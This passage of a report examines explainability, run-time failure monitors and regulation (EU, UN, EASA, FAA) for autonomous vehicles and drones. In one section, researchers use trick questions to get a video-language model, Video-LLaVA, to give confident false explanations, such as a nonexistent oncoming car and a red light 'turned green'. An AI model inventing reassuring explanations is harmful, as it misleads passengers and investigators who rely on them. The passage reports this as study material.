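| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
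| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

Deleting the false concepts helped one model a little and harmed the other. After ordinary retraining, the word-based model replaced "beach" and "forest" with "water" and "bamboo", so it still relied on backgrounds. Targeted retraining worked best in all four cases, although its results on Waterbirds with the word-based model varied by about 16 points between sessions. Enouen and Galhotra did not test it on driving.

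Engineers can make the same mistake with saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) mention some repairs that penalise a network during training for saliency on unwanted features. Suppose engineers penalise the gradient at the brake light, which is either off (0) or on (1) in every training image. The network can learn a steep step from no braking to full braking at a brightness of about 0.5. The gradient is then 0 in every training image, so the map shows no saliency at the light, but the light still controls the brakes. Engineers can catch this by switching the light on and off in recorded images and checking whether the planned braking changes.

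Explanations may also help engineers decide which inputs to leave out. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss a study by Cui and colleagues, who applied SHAP to a simulated car following another vehicle. The inputs were the distance to the vehicle ahead and two velocity components for each vehicle, and the possible actions were to slow down, hold speed or speed up. The distance and the two forward speeds had by far the largest average SHAP values, so Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest removing the other two inputs, apparently the sideways speeds. That would simplify the model, but an input with a low average can still matter in rare cases. The sideways speed of the vehicle ahead might be important when that vehicle swerves, so engineers should test such cases before removing the input.

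### Monitoring at run time

A run-time monitor tracks a driving network and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. Many monitors do not use explanations. Yu and colleagues describe some that check the planned path against rules for safe distances, and others that compare it with the predicted movements of nearby vehicles and hand control to a backup system if necessary.

Saliency maps can also be used as input to a monitor. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a traffic-sign monitor that computes a map by covering parts of the image, then measures how far that map is from a stored map for the same type of sign. In a preliminary evaluation, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) predicted steering failures better from saliency maps than an earlier method did from camera images. A later monitor, ThirdEye, turns attention maps into a suspicion score,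 for example by averaging their pixels. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses ThirdEye as a baseline for methods based on the network's uncertainty. These monitors need maps that change when the network is about to fail, but people don't have to be able to interpret the maps.

Newer monitors read the planner's inner values directly. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, use planners that keep separate lists of numbers for road users, the car itself and the map. The monitor gives each item a risk value ℓ, then combines the N values into

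g = τ × log[(1/N) × Σ exp(ℓ / τ)]

where τ controls how much the highest values dominate. A standard curve converts g into a score from 0 to 1. Suppose τ = 1 and a scene has ten items, one with a risk value of 5 and nine with −3. A plain average would be −2.2, which gives a score of 0.10. The formula gives 2.7 and a score of 0.94, so nine harmless items cannot hide a dangerous one.

Liang and colleagues tested the monitor on three planners in the CARLA simulator. It added 2.67% to the running time of one of them. They set the alarm threshold so that false alarms occurred in at most 5% of safe frames, or up to three seconds in every minute of safe driving. At that setting, the monitor warned of 50% to 73% of first failures, on average 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead.

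The researchers chose these thresholds on the test routes, which inflates the results. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, a simpler monitor that tracks sudden changes in the plan and controls caught more failures on one planner (60.1% compared with 43.7%).

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, ask whether a monitor needs access to the planner's inner values. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. A monitor that used 512 inner values of the planner VAD scored 0.868. One that used only 24 numbers, describing the car's motion, the route command and the planned path, scored 0.924. Combining the two sets of inputs gave no clear improvement. For a network that draws lane maps, inner values also scored lower, at 0.780 compared with 0.825 for outputs.

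VAD's failures in this comparison were large errors in the planned path, so a monitor that uses the path has an obvious advantage. But adding the inner values still gave no clear improvement when Advani and colleagues tested failures defined by information that the output-based monitor lacked, such as contact with the edge of the road. One probable reason Liang and colleagues' monitor beat most of its rivals is that those rivals used fixed calculations, whereas Advani and colleagues trained their output-based monitor on examples of failure.

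A developer who only needs an alarm should therefore start with the planner's outputs. A readable layer is more useful for finding what set off the alarm. Liang and colleagues' monitor can provide separate scores for road users, the car and the map, but they caution against treating the scores as causal explanations.

### Supervising a test vehicle

Less than two seconds of warning may be enough for an automatic braking system, but it is probably too little for a person. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an experiment in which Huang and Pitts gave people four or seven seconds to take over a car. With four seconds, people reacted faster but took over less well.

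A safety driver therefore needs a short explanation that is ready before the manoeuvre. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers from the security firm McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. A message such as "speed limit 85, accelerating" would give a driver a reason to intervene. The car would only need to display a value its driving system already uses. A saliency map would highlight the sign whether the car had read 35 or 85.

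Longer explanations can distract people from the road. Atakishiyev and colleagues warn of information overload and describe a study by Kim and colleagues, who tested windscreen displays in a laboratory and on real roads. Kim and colleagues found that explanations that adapted to the level of risk worked better when passengers had too much driving information to take in.

Wrong explanations can do harm. Atakishiyev and colleagues showed six driving videos to Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos. It answered ordinary questions about three of them correctly. In another video, a car was turning right, but the researchers asked why it was turning left. The model answered that the car was avoiding an oncoming vehicle, which did not exist. When they asked why another car had driven through a red light, the model answered that the light had turned green. A passenger who believed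 this answer would have no reason to stop the car.

The researchers chose the scenes and trick questions deliberately, so the results do not measure how often such errors occur. Video-LLaVA did not drive any of the cars, so even its correct answers describe what a viewer would infer from the video, not what the driving network computed. A display using such a model could reassure passengers while the driving network was failing.

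### Reconstructing a crash

Atakishiyev and colleagues use a thought experiment, the "Molly problem", to discuss crash investigations. In it, an empty self-driving car hits a girl named Molly as she crosses the road alone, with no witnesses. In a survey of 296 people, 97% expected the car's software to be aware of the collision and 94% expected it to stop the car.

Atakishiyev and colleagues divide the investigation into three phases. Before the impact, did the car obey the speed limit, detect Molly and brake? At the impact, did it register the collision and stop? Afterwards, did it alert emergency services? They propose a log of the car's actions with an explanation of each. But ordinary records of speed, detections, brake commands and messages would answer most of these questions. An explanation is needed if, for example, those records show that the car detected Molly but did not brake.

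Investigators then have time for a perturbation study, even if each saliency map takes a minute or more of masking. They can remove Molly from the recorded images and run the planner again. If the path stays the same, she probably had no influence on it, unless another cue had the same effect. They can also move her or make her easier to see, to find out what would have made the car brake. These tests require the original sensor data and the exact version of the software. If the planner samples its paths at random, investigators also need the random seed or many repeated runs.

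A readable layer helps investigators only if the car recorded its values or they can recompute them. If Molly's presence raised the "pedestrian" value but the planner didn't respond to it, the fault lies after that layer. If the value stayed low, the fault lies before it, and investigators need a post-hoc method to trace it further. Stored text is weaker evidence, especially if a separate model wrote it.

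### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Many of these difficulties arise because engineers try to explain a network that they did not build to be readable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they should build readable models instead. The main examples come from criminal justice and medicine. The argument has five premises:

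1. Readable models need not be less accurate. In data from a Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. In a project on New York's power grid, algorithms differed by at most 1%, while understanding the models helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions significantly.
2. Explanations of opaque models are unfaithful. A perfectly faithful explanation could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and users cannot tell which.
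3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. An image classifier's saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same on one photograph of a dog.
4. People cannot easily combine an opaque model's output with information that the model lacks. A judge may not know whether a risk score already reflects how serious the current crime is.
5. Adding an explanation makes troubleshooting harder, because both the model and the explanation may be wrong.

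Rudin concludes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are.

The third and fourth premises apply to driving with little change. Like the judge, a safety driver who notices a cyclist does not know whether the planner has already taken the cyclist into account. The second premise is too broad. It fits LIME, which replaces the network with a simpler model, but not perturbation studies, which run the network itself. If an engineer removes a pedestrian from a scene and the planner still chooses the same path, that result describes the planner itself, though only for the edited scene.

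The first premise is the most disputed for driving. Rudin's best evidence comes from tables whose columns already have meanings, such as age. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing alone, so any list of pixel rules long enough to drive a car would be unreadable. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but maintains that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

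Another reply is that readable features are expensive. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that readable perception systems often need datasets with labelled concepts, and that readable planners take extensive expert knowledge to design. Enouen and Galhotra avoid the labels by using models that find their own concepts, but these are more likely to learn concepts that an expert would reject. Rudin answers that in high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. Her argument is persuasive for a car that will carry the public, but less so for a research drone.

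Defenders of opaque models can also point out that large end-to-end models have led the industry. Atakishiyev and colleagues say these models optimise every stage for driving, and Kuznietsov and colleagues found no end-to-end system among the models they classed as readable by design. Neither point shows that a readable system could not compete. Rudin observes that researchers now learn deep learning but not interpretable modelling, so many never try to build a readable model.

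The measured loss in performance varies with how much of the system has to be readable. CW-Net barely changed a planner's simulated driving scores, and pruning followed by fine-tuning lowered a traffic-sign classifier's performance by at most a few percentage points. But the early system that Kim and Canny describe reduced the whole scene to a few named quantities, and it controlled the car much less accurately.

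These results support Rudin's first premise for a readable layer added to an otherwise opaque network, but not for a driving system that is readable from camera to steering wheel. Engineers who add only a readable layer still need post-hoc methods to explain the step from pixels to concepts. Rudin's weaker proposal would make the trade-off easier to judge, because a company that decided readability wasn't worth the drawbacks would have to publish its comparison of the readable and opaque models.

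## What do road and aviation regulators ask for?

Road regulators mostly want evidence of how a vehicle behaves and how its manufacturer manages risk. As of December 2026, the main road rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom do not require anyone to explain how a network's weights and activations produce a decision. EU aviation guidance comes closer to this, with separate explainability objectives for developers, investigators and operators. The main rules for cars and drones have not adopted Rudin's proposal that companies compare their opaque models with readable ones.

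Regulators know about the problem. Fernández Llorca (2024) lists opacity, unpredictability and continuous learning among the properties that distinguish AI from earlier vehicle technology.

### What an EU manufacturer has to explain

Type approval is official confirmation that a vehicle model meets the rules, and manufacturers need it before they can sell the model in the EU. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that some of the resulting duties also apply, at least indirectly, to suppliers who help develop a car's software and AI.

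The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated driving systems. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019*, a Norwegian guide to EU law, explains that manufacturers have so far used a small-series scheme with conditions on the number of registrations. The Swedish Transport Agency is preparing for approvals in unlimited series from around 2027.

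An applicant has to give the authority a package of documents, which must:

- list every input and sensed variable, with its working range and a description of how it affects the system's behaviour;
- explain the system's functions, its control strategies and the measures that keep it safe;
- outline the software architecture and show how the manufacturer determined that the driving logic had been realised;
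- include a hazard analysis that covers, among other things, the decision-making behind manoeuvres.

The authority then makes spot checks to see whether the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the manufacturer has implemented it.

The first duty comes closest to requiring an explanation of a network, but its meaning depends on what counts as a variable. If the front camera is one variable, the manufacturer can write that the system uses it to detect lanes, traffic lights and road users. If every pixel value is a variable, a two-megapixel colour camera supplies six million per frame, too many to describe individually. The documentation is also meant to be brief, so the first reading is more practical. The regulation doesn't prescribe a method for determining how a variable affects behaviour, or a test of whether the description is faithful to the network.

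Such a description can be wrong even if the engineers wrote it in good faith. In Motzkus and Bernhard's study, for example, a planner called iPad apparently ignored its rear camera. A manufacturer that listed this camera as an influence on lane changes would have described the intended design, but probably not the trained planner.

Authorities have some means of catching such errors. Test results must match the manufacturer's description, and testers must simulate faults in individual units by applying the signals that a faulty unit would send. In a modular car, they could give the planner an object list that omits a pedestrian and observe what the car does. Researchers use the same kind of intervention to test explanations. An end-to-end network may count as a single unit, in which case testers can change its inputs and outputs but do not have to change anything inside it.

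### Tests of the whole vehicle

The regulation is much more exact about behaviour. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

When another vehicle cuts in, the duty to avoid a collision depends on the time to collision (TTC), which is the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. The required values follow

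TTC ≥ v_rel / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v_rel is the difference in speed and β is the maximum braking, 6 m/s² for most vehicles. The delay ρ before braking begins is 0.1 seconds, and the time τ to reach full braking is 0.3 seconds. If the automated vehicle is 50 km/h faster than the one cutting in, it must avoid a collision whenever the TTC is above 1.41 seconds. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

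A network, a set of hand-written rules or a mixture of both can pass this test without anyone knowing which cue made the vehicle brake. The same is true of the test with harmless objects, in which the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a manhole lid or a small branch.

Passing a limited set of tests provides little evidence about rare failures. The regulation gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. A fleet that caused no deaths would still need about 30 million hours of driving to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below this target, or more than three years of driving around the clock with 1,000 vehicles. Manufacturers therefore also have to rely on simulation and argument. An explanation could strengthen the argument, for instance by showing that a network brakes for pedestrians and not merely for the crosswalks where they usually appear.

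### Eriksson on Europe's answer to opacity

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) examines how this regulation deals with systems that nobody can fully inspect. Eriksson starts from three kinds of opacity described by the sociologist Jenna Burrell: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. Eriksson adds a fourth kind, which arises because some behaviour emerges only when a vehicle interacts with its surroundings on open roads.

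Explanations of a network mainly help with the mismatch between its reasoning and human reasoning, and do little about behaviour that emerges from interactions in traffic. For example, an engineer may know exactly why a car slows down near cyclists but not how the cyclists will respond.

According to Eriksson, European type approval deals with opaque systems in three ways. It limits the conditions in which the vehicle may drive, such as its area, road types and weather. It tests how the whole system behaves in traffic scenarios instead of examining how its components work. It also relies on road tests and surveillance after sale, which makes testing a vehicle harder to distinguish from deploying it. Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that the public have become subjects in a continuing experiment.

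Under the regulation, authorities approve an automated vehicle when they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and the manufacturer stays responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. Conventional cars also carry some remaining risk, since no crash test covers every crash, but automated vehicles depend more heavily on surveillance of vehicles in use to reveal how they behave in situations nobody tested. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes the safety assessment of vehicles in use as conceptual and not yet operational.

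### What the car must record

Crash investigators depend on what the vehicle stores. Regulation 2022/1426 lists 17 kinds of occurrence, including the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision, a system failure and an aborted lane change. For each one, the vehicle records its type, date, time and position, and the software version. It also records the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate".

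These records are too coarse to reconstruct a decision. Timestamps need only be accurate to one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. The list does not include camera images, detected objects or the paths that the planner rejected. An investigator could learn that emergency braking began just before an impact, but not whether or when the network detected the pedestrian.

The "reason" could be a built-in explanation, if the vehicle records the value that triggered the manoeuvre, or a post-hoc one, if a separate program infers a likely reason afterwards. The two entries might look identical. Investigators would need to know which program wrote the entry and which part of the vehicle acted. In Motional's cyclist test, a backup system braked, so a reason taken from the planner would have been misleading.

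Images would help investigators more than reasons would, because investigators need images to rerun the planner on edited scenes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, experts working on new UN rules for automated driving proposed in May 2026 an interval for recording images, from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* describes British participation in a UN group that is working out which data investigators and safety monitors need.

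### The new UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They come in two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement and the global technical regulation to one from 1998. The UN Regulation suits countries with type approval, which recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and it takes effect only through national law.

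Neither version was binding on manufacturers by early December 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official who expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the UN Regulation will apply to every party to the 1958 agreement that has not objected or opted out.

The two texts, now UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The official summary in GlobalAutoRegs also lists a safety management system, validation by simulation, track tests and road tests, and monitoring after sale. It does not list an explanation of a network's inner workings. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules do not set one fixed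 performance threshold. During the drafting, the Japanese co-chair told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

Siddartha Khastgir, an engineer quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach technology neutral, so a manufacturer doesn't have to explain a network with billions of weights any more fully than a system built from a few pages of rules. But a safety case can contain any relevant evidence, and Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation* says that no single validation method is enough. A manufacturer can therefore include interventions on a concept layer or tests with edited scenes, and an assessor can ask for them if the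 safety argument has a gap.

A UN working group plans to submit a more detailed reference document on AI in vehicle safety systems in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A working document described by GlobalAutoRegs treats every retrained network as a new system version, which the manufacturer has to validate again. Evidence from explanations would also need to be gathered again, because retraining may change what a neuron responds to or which cue the planner uses. An intervention that worked on the old version does not show that it will work on the new one.

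### Voluntary standards

Technical standards give more detailed guidance on writing a safety case. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers requirements for AI systems in road vehicles, including their training data, testing, and monitoring in use, and calls for a safety argument that combines the results. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, similarly calls for a safety case for the whole vehicle, in which developers state their safety claims and support them with arguments and evidence. Developers can choose which technology to use.

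Neither standard requires a network to be interpretable to be considered safe. An explanation can be one piece of evidence, and its value depends on the claim it is meant to support. An engineer could support the claim that the planner responds to cyclists by showing that removing cyclists from recorded scenes changes the planned path. A saliency map that highlights cyclists would be much weaker evidence.

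BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* introduces another guide, ISO/TS 5083, which covers design, validation and activities after deployment for vehicles that can drive without constant human supervision. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that the Swedish freight company Einride describes a safety case aligned with UL 4600 for its driverless trucks. The safety case draws on backup systems for steering, braking, power, sensing and computing, which an assessor can examine without explaining any neural network.

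### Sweden's objection to Tesla

Some regulatory questions depend little on a network's inner workings, as a 2026 dispute involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) shows. The system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, steers on city streets and motorways while a person supervises. Because of that supervision, it is a driver-assistance system and Regulation 2022/1426 does not apply. The UN rule for such systems, published by UNECE, is also based on a driver supervising the system and its surroundings.

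The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised self-driving software in April 2026 and backed its introduction across the EU. On 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended that the EU's vehicle committee vote against it unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed speed limits. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, names two disputed functions: "Speed Offset", which lets the driver choose a margin above the limit, and "Contextual Max Speed", which adapts the car's speed to the traffic.

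The driver sets Speed Offset, so understanding it doesn't require a saliency map. Contextual Max Speed is less transparent. If a car drove at 60 km/h in a 50 zone, an explanation might help engineers determine whether it had misread the sign, followed the surrounding traffic or imitated fast drivers in its training data. Knowing the cause would help them repair the software, but it would not answer the Swedish administration's argument that letting automated systems routinely exceed speed limits undermines both the law and the expected safety benefits.

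Other authorities accepted the same behaviour because a person remains in charge. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding was still a concern, but that Estonia had allowed the software because the driver is ultimately responsible. Denmark's road authority gave a similar reason. *Ett steg närmre självkörande Tesla i EU* (Karlsson, 2026) reports that Finland, which had also raised concerns, allowed the system in November.

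By early December, the EU had not decided. The road-safety organisation ETSC wrote in its *Q&A* (2026) on 1 December that member states might vote soon, possibly on 15 December. Approval requires the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. According to the Danish road authority, if they reject the system, the provisional Dutch approval lapses after six months and other countries have to withdraw approvals based on it. Sweden's objection has not stopped national approvals or, so far, led to the change Sweden asked for.

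### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a model before sale. The road-safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate defects and order recalls, and in 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated or assisted driving. An explanation is therefore more likely to matter when NHTSA asks a company what caused a pattern of crashes than before the vehicle is sold.

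The UN rules could change this if the United States adopts them. NHTSA invited comments on the draft global technical regulation in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, partly to consider how the draft might relate to future domestic action. The notice creates no duty for manufacturers.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises vehicles before use if they can drive themselves safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, which is again a standard for behaviour. In the British system, explanations are most clearly useful to the inspectors the Act provides for, who investigate incidents to find out what happened and prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame.

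### How the EU's AI Act reaches cars and aircraft

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including record-keeping, human oversight and enough transparency for users to interpret the output. Most of the Act does not apply directly to vehicles or aircraft. Instead, it lists the laws that govern those sectors and requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing new rules under them.

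A transparency duty would therefore have to come through type approval for cars and through aviation safety rules for aircraft and drones. The wording "take into account" leaves regulators considerable freedom in writing the sector rules. They could require a concept display for a supervising driver, or decide that clear instructions and a warning light are enough. Even the Act's own transparency requirement concerns whether users can interpret and use the output, which is a less demanding standard than explaining how the network computed it.

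An amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay has little direct effect on a driving network, because its manufacturer still has to wait for changes to the sector rules.

### EASA's two kinds of explainability

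The aviation agency EASA has developed more specific demands. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (Level 2), and leaves more advanced automation (Level 3) for later.

Aviation engineers normally trace each software requirement to the code that fulfils it and to a test of that code. They cannot do this with a neural network, because no particular line of code makes it recognise a runway. EASA therefore proposes learning assurance, a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the finished network. The checks are meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network will perform well on new inputs.

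For a drone that uses a camera to find a landing site free of people, the developers would first define the heights, lighting and terrain in which it may operate, then show that their data cover those conditions. After training, they would test the network on separate data, convert it for the drone's processor and test it again, since compressing or pruning it may change its behaviour. These steps provide evidence about the development process and the resulting behaviour, and the network can remain opaque.

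EASA's explainability objectives for development and the time after operations serve engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. EASA asks applicants to identify who needs an explanation and why, choose suitable methods, and make sure the system records the data investigators will need. Post-hoc methods suit these users because engineers, certifiers and investigators have time to test what a method suggests.

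The operational objectives are for pilots and others who use the system in flight. Explanations given to them must be clear, relevant to the task, suitably detailed and on time. The applicant should also establish that the explanation is valid. A message such as "person near landing site" could meet these objectives if it comes from a value the decision depends on.

The concept paper is guidance, so an applicant can propose another way to show that a system is safe. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The specifications build on the concept paper and respond to the AI Act. If the EU makes them binding for particular aircraft, they will be the clearest legal requirement for explainability in either sector.

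To help industry meet such demands, the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE jointly drafted ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for aviation products that contain machine learning. An agency can accept such a standard as one means of showing compliance. ED-324/ARP6983 focuses on how developers specify, train and verify a system, so following it would not by itself establish what any neuron represents.

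The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. The FAA recommends introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses, and advises engineers to treat AI as a tool and avoid describing it as if it were a person. The roadmap sets priorities for research and rule-making but does not require applicants to submit explanations.

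### Which drones would face these demands

EU rules divide drone flights into three categories by risk. The open category covers low-risk flights by drones under 25 kilograms that the pilot keeps in sight. Operators need no authorisation, and the drone may not fly autonomously. EASA's machine-learning objectives would therefore matter little for an ordinary camera drone, even if it uses a neural network to follow its owner.

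In the specific category, which includes many flights beyond the pilot's sight, the operator usually has to assess the risks and obtain an authorisation. Design requirements increase with the risk. An operator might need little evidence about the network in a drone that inspects power lines in an empty area, but EASA might have to verify the design of a drone that flies over a town. The certified category covers the riskiest flights, such as those that carry passengers, and its aircraft need certification much as conventional aircraft do. Explainability objectives would mainly affect this category and the riskier flights in the specific category.

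The 2024 guidance does not cover some of the most capable drones, including those that fly with no human able to intervene, which would belong to Level 3. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, so it would not cover a controller like the one He and colleagues explained with SHAP values. In the United States, small drones flown under the FAA's basic commercial rules need no airworthiness certificate, so their developers have no certification process in which to submit an explanation.

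### Explanations as evidence

The survey *Explanations in autonomous driving* (2021) argues that explanations can help authorities assess whether a vehicle complies with the rules. Whether they do depends on what a regulator asks for, because each demand calls for a different kind of explanation and a different check of its faithfulness.

| Demand | Most suitable explanation | What the authority would need to know |
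|---|---|---|
| Describe how each input affects behaviour (EU type approval) | Perturbation studies that remove or change a sensor or an object | Whether the altered inputs are realistic, and whether testers also hid redundant cues together |
| Support a claim in a safety case (UN rules, UL 4600) | Edited scenes, or interventions on a readable layer | How engineers chose the scenes, and how much information bypasses the layer |
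| Record the reason for a manoeuvre (EU type approval) | Logged values that the planner used | Whether changing a value changes the manoeuvre, and whether another system took over |
| Support development and investigation (EASA) | Saliency maps or learned features, followed by perturbation studies | Whether the result depends on the trained weights and recurs when engineers repeat the analysis |
| Inform an operator in flight (EASA) | A few concept values or a short message | How often the message is wrong, how late it arrives and whether the decision depends on it |

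An authority could test whether an explanation is faithful by asking the manufacturer to use it to predict the vehicle's behavior in edited scenes, such as "without the cyclist, the car will not slow down". The authority would choose the scenes, as it already chooses test parameters under Regulation 2022/1426, and run the approved software on them. If the scenes were a random sample and all of 59 predictions came true, the authority could be 95% confident that at least 95% of such predictions are correct. Any wrong prediction would show where the explanation needs correcting.

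The manufacturer would not have to publish its network for this. EU rules already let it keep confidential safety analyses on its own premises, as long as the authority can inspect them. The rules could also require manufacturers to state the limits of each explanation method. A close precedent is a June 2026 proposal for the UN rules, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation tool they use as evidence.
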